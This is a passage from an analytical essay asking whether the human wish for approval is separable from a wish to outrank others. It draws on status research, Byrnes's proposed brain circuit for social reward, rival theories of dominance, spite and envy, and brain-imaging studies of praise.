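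Much of the evidence concerns well-being. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, even after controlling for how accepted they felt. When business students graduated and moved into jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than having any other measured need met.

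Anderson and colleagues' definition of status makes it hard to separate Anna from Ben, because it combines respect, admiration and voluntary deference from other people. Everyone in a group can respect everyone else, so respect could satisfy Anna. Deference is harder to share equally because, as they describe it, people who defer to someone place that person above themselves. The review's evidence also mixes the two. Everyone in those 123 countries could truthfully have said that others treated them with respect. But the review also cites a study in England which found that people were more satisfied with life if they earned more than their neighbours, which not everyone can do. The review may well be right that people have a basic desire of this kind, but it doesn't show whether they want esteem or superiority.

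The review leaves out dominance, so it has no bearing on the drive to feel feared that Byrnes proposes. It is also weaker evidence than it might seem that the desire for status is innate. To check whether the desire is a by-product, Anderson and colleagues concentrated on one rival explanation, the need to belong. But status brings other benefits, including influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources. They argue that these rewards would probably give people a strong and widespread desire for status even if evolution had not, and a desire that arose that way would be learned.

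Research on pride measures esteem without reference to rank. Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the Architecture of Pride across Small-Scale Societies*, studied 567 people in ten communities in Central and South America, Africa and Asia. Some rated how well they would think of a person with a certain quality or achievement, and others rated how proud they would feel if it were their own. Within each community, the things that would make people proudest were usually those their neighbours valued most, with an average correlation of 0.66. Sznycer and colleagues take this as evidence that pride evolved to steer people towards what others will value them for.

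The audience rated one person at a time, so the ratings measure absolute esteem. But the result does not show that pride depends on absolute esteem alone. If a woman's neighbours come to think better of her while their opinions of everyone else stay the same, she gains esteem and moves up relative to the others, so Anna and Ben would both be prouder of whatever their neighbours valued more. To find out whether pride is relative, researchers would have to keep the audience's opinion of a person fixed and change its opinion of someone else. For example, they could test whether a baker becomes less proud of her bread when her neighbours admire it as much as ever but have started to admire a new baker's bread even more.

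### Separate scores and separate drives

People's behaviour gives some support to the idea of separate motives for approval and rank. Some people pay to bring others down even when they gain no money from it, while many others with the same opportunity never do. An equally strong desire for approval in everyone would not easily explain this. But none of these experiments let people give up some of their own approval just to lower someone else's. Zizzo and Oswald's players destroyed money, and the saboteurs in Rennes and Lyon had an audience that could see their ranks.

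Better questionnaires would not reveal where the motives come from. Some people love coffee and dislike tea, others the reverse, and these tastes can last for decades. Both tastes could come from the same reward, the lift from caffeine, in people who grew up with different drinks, so they don't imply separate innate drives for coffee and tea.

Wanting approval and wanting rank could both develop from a single inborn drive. Suppose two boys are born with exactly the same drive for approval. One boy's parents praise each of their children for whatever he or she has done, while the other's praise only the child who has done best that week. The second boy will notice that he gets more praise when his sister does badly, and he may come to enjoy her failures for their own sake. As men, the two might give the same answers about wanting admiration but very different answers about wanting their rivals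 to fail. A questionnaire given to many such men would show two separate scores, although each man was born with only one drive.

A correlation doesn't establish a shared drive either. Hunger and thirst come from separate innate drives, but they would be correlated among hikers at the end of a long day if some had carried food and water and others had carried neither. The correlation of 0.43 between admiration and rivalry is positive but well below 1, and neither fact shows whether they come from the same drive.

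## A proposed brain circuit for wanting approval

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a hypothetical built-in circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that could make people want approval. This approach starts with the brain, whereas games and questionnaires start with behaviour and leave the drives behind it uncertain. In November 2025, Byrnes published two further posts on how the circuit would shape everyday life. If the circuit exists, its inputs determine whether approval works in people as an absolute, relative or rank-based reward.

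The circuit has to make people react to things that no gene can refer to, such as the news that Xiu finds them cute. Byrnes suggests that the steering system doesn't need to understand the news, because it can detect how another person seems to feel, which is simpler.

### Picking up another person's feelings

The circuit begins with crude detectors for other people. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem reacts automatically to faces, voices and the way people walk, and that any of these reactions switches on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of a person". Learned associations can switch it on too, so thinking of a friend in another city also works.

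The circuit also needs small predictors, which learn during life to anticipate the steering system's signals. One predicts pleasure. When a boy eats ice cream and notices how much he is enjoying it, this predictor learns which pattern in his cortex goes with real pleasure. The boy also learns, from many such occasions, that pleasure goes with smiling.

Now he looks at his mother, who is smiling. The person signal switches on, and Byrnes proposes that for a fraction of a second it disconnects the boy's concepts of feelings from his own body, so that they respond instead to whatever he is looking at. His mother's smile brings up the idea of smiling, which brings up the idea of pleasure, and the predictor reacts much as it would to his own pleasure. Because the person signal is on, the steering system treats the result as his mother's pleasure.

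The predictor must not learn at that moment. The boy may not be feeling much himself, so if the predictor were repeatedly corrected to match his body's real state, it would gradually stop responding to other people's smiles. In Byrnes's model, it therefore learns only while the boy is attending to his own feelings.

In the discussion of the 2026 revision of the post, one reader doubted this step, arguing that the thought "she's happy" has too little in common with the experience of happiness for a predictor trained on one to respond reliably to the other. Byrnes replied that they only need to overlap, just as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" both involve the concept of juggling. The reader suggested instead that people have built-in detectors for other people's expressions. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That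 counts against detectors for faces, but built-in detectors for laughter or sobbing would work for blind people too.

### The sign and size of the reward

Whether another person's pleasure feels good depends on who they are. Byrnes proposes a signal he calls the friend-enemy parameter. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure feels good and their displeasure feels bad. When it is negative, the effects reverse.

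Byrnes suspects that two groups of neurons produce this signal, each inhibiting the other, as happens with hunger and fullness. If so, a person cannot feel like both a friend and an enemy at the same instant, although the feeling could flip within a second or two. In his example, someone saying that Genghis Khan's massacres were catastrophic but that he was a talented leader might switch from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend halfway through the sentence. Byrnes has not worked out in detail how the brain sets the parameter. He suggests that people who make good things happen, such as those who bring food when one is hungry, drift towards the friend side.

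Physiological arousal, the body's momentary alertness, sets the size of the reward. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but more is at stake in a conversation with the boss, so the boss's pleasure or annoyance has a bigger effect.

Byrnes gives diagrams and no equation. The product below is a simplified summary of those diagrams, not a formula of his own:

reward = D × F × A × P

D is 1 when the brain registers that one is thinking of a person, and 0 otherwise. F is the friend-enemy parameter, which ranges from −1 to +1. A is arousal, which is never negative. P is how pleased the other person seems, and it is negative if they seem displeased.

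Suppose the neighbour and the boss both have F = 0.5 and seem equally pleased, with P = 2. If arousal is 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the boss, the rewards are 1 and 3. If a quarrel changes the boss's F to −0.5, the boss's pleasure gives a reward of −3. Very low arousal shrinks every reward from the circuit, which is how Byrnes explains sociopathy.

Byrnes thinks the product is incomplete, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, and seeing someone as an enemy instead of a friend changes the kind of reaction a person has as well as its sign.

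### From caring about others to wanting to be liked

The formula doesn't refer to what the other person is thinking about, so the circuit would seem to make people want their friends to be happy for any reason. Byrnes argues that it also makes them want to be liked, because of when it fires.

Suppose Zoe looks up and meets Anna's eye. Eye contact triggers Anna's detectors for other people and raises her arousal, so her circuit fires strongly. At that moment, Zoe is almost certainly thinking about Anna. Anna's circuit therefore responds most strongly to Zoe's feelings when Zoe is thinking about her. After thousands of such moments with many people, Anna learns to want others to feel good when they think of her.

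The same happens when someone turns to face her or says "hey" to get her attention. Byrnes thinks animals have had detectors for being looked at for a very long time. For example, a mouse hiding from a fox needs to start running once the fox turns towards it.

The circuit does not detect what Zoe is thinking. If she is still smiling at a joke from a minute ago when she makes eye contact with Anna, Anna gets the reward anyway. The reward works as a reward for being liked only because people who look at someone are usually thinking about them.

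Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish to be liked vary somewhat independently from person to person, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than she learns compassion. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse pattern, because they notice people readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

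This explanation makes the theory hard to test with questionnaires, because a shared circuit is compatible with a strong correlation between compassion and the wish to be liked, and also with a weak one if the two have different triggers. Byrnes offers one prediction, that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He says he has not checked it and does not hold it strongly.

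### Four kinds of reward

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one, and to give credit instead of blame |
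| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

"Friend" here includes strangers a person looks up to, such as a favourite singer. Byrnes uses the four names for groups of situations in which the circuit gives a reward, not for four separate drives in the brain.

He is also more cautious now about calling the whole table one circuit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suspects that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, even if they work in similar ways. Sympathy and Approval Reward, by contrast, come from the same cells in different situations. If this is right, an injury or mutation could remove schadenfreude and leave sympathy intact, but could not easily remove the wish for approval without also damaging sympathy.

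### What Approval Reward leads to

People can get these rewards even when they are alone. Byrnes explains this using the example of a spider. Learned predictors extend the bad feeling from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby, so a frightened person can't feel better just by closing their eyes. The predictors do the same for approval, so a person is rewarded when they realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

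The most direct result is that people seek credit and avoid blame. A friend who has just received help is usually pleased with the helper, and Byrnes thinks this explains much ordinary helpfulness. It also leads people to sugar-coat reports and pretend not to know about problems. Powerful people can choose their company and may choose flatterers, who are pleasant to be around. The people around them also feel an unusually strong urge to please them, because meeting someone powerful is so arousing.

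Following norms comes from the same reward. If a boy's friends like baggy jeans, wearing them links him in their minds with something they already enjoy. He follows the norms of people whose opinions matter to him. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or flout the norms of 40-year-olds.

On this account, people feel pride when they imagine others approving of them. Picturing an admired friend's reaction brings a faint version of the reward of the real reaction, and people can do it at any time. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph.

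This habit also shapes how people see themselves. When people think of themselves as a certain kind of person, they are partly imagining how they look to others, so it feels good to claim traits their friends admire. Traits their friends scorn feel more like lapses or outside urges, which is how the person whose friends all loved the outdoors felt about reading in bed. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to a special instinct for self-deception, but Byrnes considers such an instinct implausible as neuroscience.

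Pride can also begin with a person's own tastes. The *Notes* describe Bob, who loves wine. He gets excited when he sees anyone else enthuse about wine, and the excitement turns into admiration for them. He can then take pride in being a wine connoisseur, because the people he now admires would approve.

Byrnes thinks imagined disapproval weighs on people even when they are sure nobody will find out what they did. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, since knowing the spider cannot escape does not make the anxiety go away. But he concedes that the effect may be very small, and that people often break norms when they expect to get away with it.

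The same reward leads people to pursue prestige, though not dominance, because many people are pleased to see someone who is widely liked and admired. Byrnes thinks he likes bringing Zoe good news because her happiness as she hears it is itself the reward, and that any gain in her opinion of him is incidental. Some writers, who think that people want prestige above all and that everything else is a means to it, would say he likes it because it will raise her opinion of him. Byrnes admits that both theories predict more or less the same behaviour.

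The formula also shows how people can escape disapproval without earning approval. They can avoid thinking about a critic (D), come to see the critic as an enemy (F), decide that the critic doesn't matter (A), or persuade themselves that the critic is secretly impressed (P). Byrnes describes all four, as well as an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video-game boss, and beams even after the adult has twice said he doesn't care. The boy's brain seems to fill in the adult's feelings with his own, and the reward depends on how pleased the adult seems to him.

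### How Byrnes changed his mind about wanting to be liked

Byrnes used to treat the wish to be liked or admired as a separate innate drive. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring* (Byrnes, 2024), he proposed that the pleasure he gets from imagining Tom's good opinion depends on how much he likes Tom multiplied by how much he imagines Tom likes him. Later that year he explained the wish as a by-product of the more general circuit, and in the multiplication he replaced his liking for Tom with how much seems to be at stake with Tom. One reason was that he would probably react strongly to praise from a boss he liked only mildly. Similarly, his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

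In a note added in May 2026, he says he is more confident than ever that something innate makes people want to be liked. But he no longer speaks of a "drive to feel liked or admired". He now describes an innate drive that produces Approval Reward, and he treats wanting to be liked as one of its effects, alongside seeking credit, avoiding blame and following norms.

One argument for an innate drive comes from his theory of learning. He thinks people keep wanting something only if an innate reward follows it within about a second, or if they consciously have a further goal in mind, like someone going upstairs to fetch a sweater. People who enjoy being liked are rarely thinking about its long-term benefits, so being liked must itself trigger an innate reward. The argument is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that theory.

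The change also weakens Byrnes's earlier argument, which relied on a preference for Tom Hanks's good opinion over that of a more useful official. If the size of the reward depends on the stakes, the official's approval ought to count for more. Byrnes could answer that arousal depends on how momentous a meeting feels, not how useful it would be, and he does say that admiring someone gives them the power to crush one's self-esteem. But then having a lot at stake with someone partly means already caring what they think, and the stakes were supposed to explain why one cares.

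His 2024 post also suggests that people may get used to being liked, so that only being liked more than usual still feels good. They would then compare their present approval with their past approval, not with anyone else's. A group of such people could all gain approval together, but none of them would stay satisfied for long.

### Punishing people who break norms

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. Carol can win Doris's approval by being honest, and Byrnes thinks she can also win it by criticising Ella for lying.

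A reader of his post on Approval Reward pointed out a gap. Unless people already know that humans punish what they disapprove of, attacking a liar doesn't show that Carol values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone, neither Carol nor anyone else would have reason to expect approval for it, so approval could sustain the practice but something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims could have done so where the offence hurts someone, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

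Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. The first step is that people get angry for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes it more likely that Alice will have a worse evening. This moves Alice's friend-enemy parameter for Beth towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry and wants to punish her.

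In the second step, everyone has seen many quarrels like this and has learned that people get angry at those whose behavior they consider bad. Carol can use this to get Doris's approval, which she enjoys. If she gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty.

The reader found this plausible, if Byrnes could say more about how the friend-enemy parameter changes. The reply is also a concession on the main point, because the first punishments come from treating someone as an enemy, not from wanting approval. Someone with Approval Reward who never saw anyone as an enemy would have to learn to punish by watching others or by working out that punishment prevents harm.

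### How strong the evidence is

No one has found this circuit. Byrnes told a reader that, as far as he knows, no one has identified the neurons behind the friend-enemy parameter. He thinks they are probably two of the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied, especially in humans. In his original post, he calls the person detectors and the predictors rock-solid and feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings. He describes the circuits built from these parts as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. A May 2026 preprint version draws on published research about visual reflexes in the brainstem and learning in the amygdala. That research supports some of the parts, but not his proposal for how they fit together.

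Experiments on mice offer some indirect support. Askham (2021) reported in *Brain circuit makes social interactions rewarding, may be altered in autism* that mice find social contact less rewarding when researchers block the connections between the amygdala and the hypothalamus. So the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find his circuit, plays a part in social reward. The result does not show that mice care what other mice think of them, or that their brains sort other mice into friends and enemies.

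Byrnes would prefer to test the theory by finding the brain's built-in face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination. He has little faith in psychological experiments. One reader suggested recording people's cheek and brow muscles while prompting them alternately to admire and condemn the same rival. If the rival can't feel like both a friend and an enemy to them at once, their expressions should switch without blending. Byrnes answered that an apparent blend might be two expressions in very quick succession, and that he could easily explain either outcome. If the theory can explain almost any behaviour, the many everyday examples that fit it are weak evidence too.

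*Pride*, a page by the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology, describes a rival theory in which the mind has evolved mechanisms for estimating how much others will value an action, and delivers those estimates as feelings such as pride. In Byrnes's theory, pride is a learned habit of imagining approval. Both theories predict Sznycer and colleagues' finding that people are proudest of what their neighbours value, so that finding doesn't favour either one.

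### No input for a third person

All the circuit's inputs concern one other person at a time. They are whether Anna is thinking of her teacher, whether the teacher feels like a friend, how much is at stake, and how pleased the teacher seems. None of them measures what the teacher thinks of Ben. It follows that Approval Reward, as Byrnes draws the circuit, is an absolute reward, though he does not say so himself.

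Suppose the teacher counts fully as a friend (F = 1), arousal is 1, and the teacher's pleasure with Anna is 6. Anna's Approval Reward is 6 whether the teacher's pleasure with Ben is 2 or 10. If Approval Reward were her only motive, she would not give up any of the teacher's approval just to lower Ben's.

Sympathy Reward makes her even less inclined to rivalry. If Ben is her friend and praise makes him happy, his happiness rewards her too. This would be like giving λ a negative value in the relative reward, so that other people's approval adds to her own reward. If Ben is her enemy, the sign flips, which is one way she could come to want him to fail.

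The teacher's approval can still depend on how pupils compare with each other. If the teacher is pleased only with the best essay in the class, Anna can please the teacher only by beating everyone else. The teacher can also meet only one pupil's eye at a time, so pupils may compete for attention even if none of them cares about rank.

Carol's attack on Ella is only a way to win Doris's good opinion, though it could also look like rank-seeking because Ella's reputation suffers and Carol's improves. If Doris already knew how much Carol valued honesty, Carol would have much less to gain from the attack.

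## Where a wish to outrank others could come from

Byrnes's circuit could explain Anna, but not Ben or the students in Rennes and Lyon who paid to push others down a ranking. Perhaps evolution gave people a wish for status, or a drive to make others submit. Ben and the students might also have acted out of spite, or have learned that rank is useful. One person could have all of these reasons, but it matters to a designer which would remain if the approval motive were removed, and which would accompany it if it were kept.

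### Status as an innate goal

On the simplest account, people are born wanting status itself, and they want approval because it brings status or shows that they have it. The writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson defend views of this kind. In *Social Status* (2015), Simler describes two sets of instincts, one for dominating and submitting and one for seeking prestige and admiring it. In *Status Explains Lots*, Hanson argues that dominance and prestige strongly influence behaviour and that social scientists neglect them.

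Simler's main example is the Arabian babbler, a small desert bird that lives in groups of three to 20. Drawing on Amotz Zahavi's work, he reports that babblers compete to help each other. The top male often forces the second-ranked male off the treetop where he is watching for predators and takes over, even though the bird on watch goes hungry and is more exposed to hawks. Babblers sometimes stop each other from feeding the chicks, and one that offers food to a superior may get a beating. Birds next to each other in rank compete most fiercely. Simler thinks that helping earns prestige, and that other babblers interfere less with a prestigious bird's mating and are slower to challenge it to a fight.

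The babblers seem to behave like Ben. But only one bird can take the watch at a time, so a bird that only wanted its group to value it might also have to push others aside. The beatings are harder to explain by that wish alone.

Simler's theory fits Anna at least as well when he applies it to people. He thinks people admire anyone who would make a good ally, whereas Henrich and Gil-White think people admire those they hope to learn from. One of Simler's counterexamples to their view is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who he says must respect other grandmasters even though he plays better than they do. If the best player can admire players below him, grandmasters can all admire each other. This kind of admiration becomes scarce only when the admirer has room for few allies, like a captain picking a team.

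Many people would deny chasing status. A cellist might say she practises because she loves the music. Simler and Hanson's book *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) argues that people hide such motives even from themselves. If so, her sincere denial is weak evidence. Byrnes doubts that evolution could build such a specific blind spot. He compares it to editing the code of an untrained image classifier so that, once trained, it misjudges only the shape of Toyota Camry tyres. No edit would do this, because the classifier learns about tyres only during training. But ordinary wishful thinking would be enough to make the cellist prefer the more flattering explanation, without any special instinct.

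### Whether genes could specify status

Byrnes has a similar objection to an innate goal of status. Genes cannot refer to ideas that each brain learns for itself, and status is an especially abstract idea, covering film stars, professors and the most popular table in a school canteen. In *Social status part 2/2*, he therefore describes innate drives to be a leader or to imitate successful people as "at the wrong level". Genes can build simpler reactions, from which wishes like these develop.

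Eli Tyre (2024) argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that evolution succeeded in making humans want social status. Some people spend decades pursuing prestige in careers that did not exist when the human brain evolved. Tyre contrasts this with male sexual desire, which responds to particular features such as unwrinkled skin and does not fade when a man learns that a woman is infertile. Tyre cannot write a similar list for status, because its markers differ between cultures and keep changing. People even seek prestige on internet forums, where they have reputations but never see each other's faces.

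Byrnes replied that the reward begins with face-to-face meetings and learning extends it to similar situations, including online ones. He doubts that people need a single idea of status to behave this way. In the discussion of Tyre's post, he describes a boy called Bob who wants to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dreams of being a movie star at dinner. The same built-in system could make both futures attractive without Bob connecting them. Similarly, a caveman could plan to get meat one day and vegetables another without a concept of eating that covers both.

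Another commenter had learned that grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but felt no new desire to be groomed. So what people want is narrower than status in general. Another objection was that the theory explains too much, since it can account for a man spending the evening with friends (to improve his standing with them) or staying at work (to get a promotion). Someone replied that the theory at least predicts he will avoid the many things that would lower his status.

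Even if Tyre is right, the forum example supports an innate approval motive as much as an innate rank motive. A forum member can enjoy a growing number of upvotes while everyone else's grows just as fast. It would be better evidence for a rank motive if members stopped enjoying their upvotes when they learned that others were getting more.

In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson argues that evolution happened to encode one particular way of detecting relative status, just as it could have made people recognise water by smell or by feel. This partly avoids Byrnes's objection, because genes might specify a few cues without specifying the whole idea of status. The brain would still have to use those cues to compare people.

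If status is a single innate goal, the desire for approval and the desire for rank cannot be separated. Someone who lost the goal would lose both desires, and a programmer who copied the human desire for approval would also copy the desire for rank. Simler treats dominance and prestige as separate systems, so in his version a desire for dominance could survive the loss of prestige-seeking.

### A drive to feel feared

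Byrnes attributes dominance-seeking to a separate drive. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes a second circuit that works much like the one behind approval, except that it responds to another person's apparent fear or submission instead of their pleasure. Arousal again sets the size of the reward, and eye contact makes the circuit fire more strongly. He also calls the drive a "drive to receive submission", and isn't sure which name is better. He suspects that the circuit responds to a single brain signal that leads both to submissive behaviour, such as a rat rolling onto its back, and to fear and flight.

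A wish to outrank others could have evolved because an animal whose rivals submit gets the first choice of food and mates without having to fight for them. *Dominance in humans*, a review by Zeng and colleagues, covers evidence that dominance increases people's influence and reproductive success independently of prestige, and that humans have a specialised psychology for it. This evidence supports treating dominance separately from approval, but it does not show that other people's fear is rewarding in itself, since a person could use threats just to get what they want.

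Byrnes notes that his circuit would misfire if a bully threatened two friends and one saw the other give in. The circuit would detect a frightened, submissive person and reward the onlooker, who has gained nothing. He suggests that the circuit could switch off whenever the onlooker feels afraid or submissive too.

His fix would not cover every case. A calm nurse may have a patient who is terrified of needles. Since the circuit detects fear but not its cause, it would reward her for the patient's terror. Sympathy might outweigh that reward, and the circuit would fire less if the patient were staring at the needle instead of at her. But a drive that evolved to reward being dominant would need some way to detect who or what the other person fears.

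A drive to have others submit is close to the rank motive because submission is hard to share equally. If one person in every pair gives way, a class of thirty has 435 instances of submission to divide among its members, the same fixed total as under the rank reward. But the drive doesn't require anyone to come first. A corporal who enjoys being obeyed can get plenty of obedience from his privates while taking orders from a sergeant, and he loses nothing if the privates obey the sergeant too. Ben would mind being below the sergeant, but he could be content with winning the essay prize without frightening anybody.

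Submission doesn't have to produce a ranking. Byrnes mentions an anecdote from Reddit about hens whose pecking order forms a loop. If A gives way to B, B to C, and C to A, each hen receives submission from one other hen, but none is on top. This would satisfy hens that wanted some submission, but not hens that wanted to be first.

If this drive exists, a person who lost the approval motive would still enjoy being feared. A person with the approval motive but not this drive might still use threats, but only as a means to something else.

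### Spite and envy

Rivalry could also come from Byrnes's approval circuit when its sign flips, so that an enemy's displeasure feels good. He thinks a mildly negative friend-enemy parameter makes a person hate someone, and an extremely negative one makes them want to attack right away. If Anna comes to see Ben as an enemy, she will enjoy his bad marks and will look to others as if she wants to outrank him.

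But Anna's spite is directed at Ben, not at his place in the class. Suppose Clara is first, Ben second and Anna third. Under the rank reward, Anna would gain as much by overtaking Clara as by overtaking Ben. If she is acting out of spite and Clara is her friend, she will want Ben to fail and Clara to do well. She will also enjoy Ben's toothache, though it affects nobody's marks. If Ben drops to last place, she will still enjoy his misfortunes. If they make up, she will stop wanting him to fail, even if he keeps beating her.

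Spite is easy to confuse with rank-seeking because competition creates enemies. If the teacher gives only one prize and Ben wins it, he makes Anna's day worse. In Byrnes's model, this moves him towards the enemy side, just as wanting sushi moved Beth. The competitors who harm us most are often those slightly ahead of us, so a spiteful person's targets may look much like a rank-seeker's.

The experiment by Charness and his colleagues gives mixed evidence on this. The students went easier on schoolmates, as expected if people spare their friends. But they mostly targeted whoever was just above them, which is hard to explain by personal grudges. Byrnes could say that being ahead is enough to make a stranger an enemy, since he thinks the parameter can flip within seconds. But then spite would no longer be very different from a rank motive.

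In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes also sketches an envy reaction, which he calls massively oversimplified. If a person is unhappy and notices that someone else is happy, the brain issues a negative reward. Genes could build this comparison because it uses two simple signals, one's own feelings and the other person's apparent feelings. But it compares happiness rather than standing. A pupil who is miserable about his own essay would hate to see Anna beaming over hers, but he wouldn't mind if he were pleased with his own, so a whole class of such pupils could be content together.

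A spiteful person could enjoy an enemy's failures even without wanting approval. Someone who wanted approval but felt no spite would want praise without wanting anyone else to suffer. Having both motives is risky because each contest for approval gives the person new enemies to feel spite toward.

### Learning to want rank

People may also learn to want rank because it gets them other things, as Byrnes accepts. His cliff example suggests a way to tell a learned reason from an innate one. People stay back from a cliff edge because they know a fall would hurt them, and also because evolution built in a fear of heights. A thick glass floor would separate the two reasons, since a visitor who knows the glass will hold has no practical reason to worry but may feel anxious anyway.

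Trying to outrank others in a contest with nothing to win would be like the visitor's anxiety on the glass floor. Students in Rennes and Lyon did extra work for rank alone, which looks similar, but they had spent years in schools where rank mattered, and twenty minutes of work is too short a time to unlearn that.

Some behaviour fits the learned account better than an innate wish to lead. In two examples from Byrnes, people give up the lead when leading would be risky for them. A tourist in a dangerous country is glad to let the guide decide everything, and a nervous worker moving an expensive machine is relieved when a colleague takes charge, because the colleague will get most of the blame if they drop it. This is only modest evidence, because fear could also outweigh a strong innate drive.

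Other disputes look like contests for rank but aren't. Byrnes imagines a woman of 30 who snaps at her mother for gently suggesting that she leave her girlfriend. The daughter only wants to run her own love life, and the mother isn't trying to outrank her. People may also defer just to avoid trouble. Byrnes says he would be unusually deferential if he sat next to Kim Kardashian on a plane, although he has no wish to impress her. A group can therefore have a stable order of who defers to whom even if nobody in it cares about rank.

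In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked or admired is innate because it appears early in life and in every culture, and because people struggle to stop caring even when nothing depends on it. He also cites how much the wish varies between individuals. Useful habits that everyone learns tend to be uniform, he argues, and nearly everybody scratches an itch with their fingernails, whereas innate traits such as sensitivity to pain or hunger differ from person to person.

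One reader thought that learning could explain nearly all of this. Babies need other people's care to survive, so children in every culture have reason to learn early that other people's opinions matter. On this view, a compliment from Taylor Swift is exciting because attention from someone like her could bring many benefits. The reader also objected that Byrnes was treating both universality and variation as evidence for genes, and reported feeling no emotions about status. Byrnes answered that he meant a drive that exists in all cultures but varies in strength among people within each one. He suggested that the reader's drive might be too weak to notice, just as his own children get cranky when they are hungry but hardly feel any desire to eat.

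Byrnes's reply is reasonable, but variation is a poor guide to whether the rank motive is innate. Suppose researchers found that children resemble their biological parents in how much they want to outrank others, even when adoptive parents raise them. Height could explain the resemblance, since it also runs in families and Byrnes suspects that people instinctively size each other up and give way to those who are taller. Tall children might find that taking charge usually works, and come to like it. Their liking for rank would then be partly genetic, even though they had no innate drive for it.

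Other critics go further and treat status as a form of power. One commenter on Tyre's post cited Jacob Cannell's view that status is a proxy for "empowerment", meaning influence over the future. Another had argued years earlier that status helps with almost any goal. Tyre conceded that this weakened the claim that evolution had shaped people to pursue status, since evolution might have given them only various wants and the ability to find ways to satisfy them.

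If the learned account is right, people without the approval motive would still compete for rank, because it would bring them money, food and influence. The approval motive would add another reason to seek it. *Social status part 2/2* gives the example of a visiting chief executive who emails two employees to ask for a restaurant recommendation. Both know a pizza place that everyone loves, and each wants to be the one who replies, because the executive will be grateful to whoever suggested it. Neither needs to care about outranking the other, but only one of them will get the credit. After enough contests like this, they could start to enjoy winning for its own sake.

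### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts differ about two imaginary people, one who has lost the approval motive but is otherwise unchanged, and one whose only social drive is the approval motive.

| Source of the rank motive | Without the approval motive | With approval as the only social drive | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status is an innate goal | The wish for rank goes too | The wish for rank comes with it | People who crave admiration but don't mind when others get more |
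| A drive to feel feared | Still enjoys others' submission | Uses threats only as a means | Bullies who get no pleasure from fear unless it brings them something |
| Spite | Still enjoys enemies' failures | Has no wish for anyone to suffer | People who sabotage friends as readily as enemies to move up a place |
| Innate envy | Still resents happier people when unhappy | Does not mind others' happiness | People who resent others' happiness just as much when happy themselves |
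| Learning | Seeks rank where it brings other benefits | Seeks rank where it brings approval | Young children who want to outrank others before rank has ever brought them anything |

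## Brain imaging of praise, comparison and rank

Researchers can scan people's brains while praising them, paying them less than a partner or threatening their place in a ranking, and see whether the same regions respond. They cannot remove the approval motive from a volunteer to see whether the wish for rank survives.

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen levels. Blood rich in oxygen flows to active brain tissue over a few seconds, so fMRI tracks the activity of neurons indirectly and with a delay. The scanner measures the brain in small blocks called voxels, often about 3 millimetres on each side, and takes a new reading of each one every two or three seconds. Researchers studying reward look mostly at the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that helps people learn what leads to reward. It includes the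 caudate nucleus, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens, which is in the lower part of the striatum (the ventral striatum).

### Praise and money

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people on two days. On the first day, participants picked one of three cards in each round and won 0, 30 or 60 yen. They then answered personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video, and the researchers told them that other people would judge them by these. On the second day, they saw their own photograph with words that the judges had supposedly chosen, though every participant saw the same words. Flattering words and money activated overlapping areas of the striatum.

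Korn, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, used more realistic praise. Groups of five strangers played Monopoly for 75 minutes and then rated each other on 80 traits, such as politeness. Later, 27 German and 28 Chinese participants rated themselves on each trait in a scanner and saw the ratings the other players had supposedly given them. Korn and colleagues link the ventral striatum to how positive such feedback is. They link a different network to what they call comparison, which is the gap between how people see themselves and how others see them, not a comparison of rank. Players' finishing places in Monopoly did not correlate with how they responded to the feedback.

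Anna's and Ben's striata should both respond to praise in experiments like these. If they don't know how the others did, a compliment is good news for both of them.

### Other people's gains and losses

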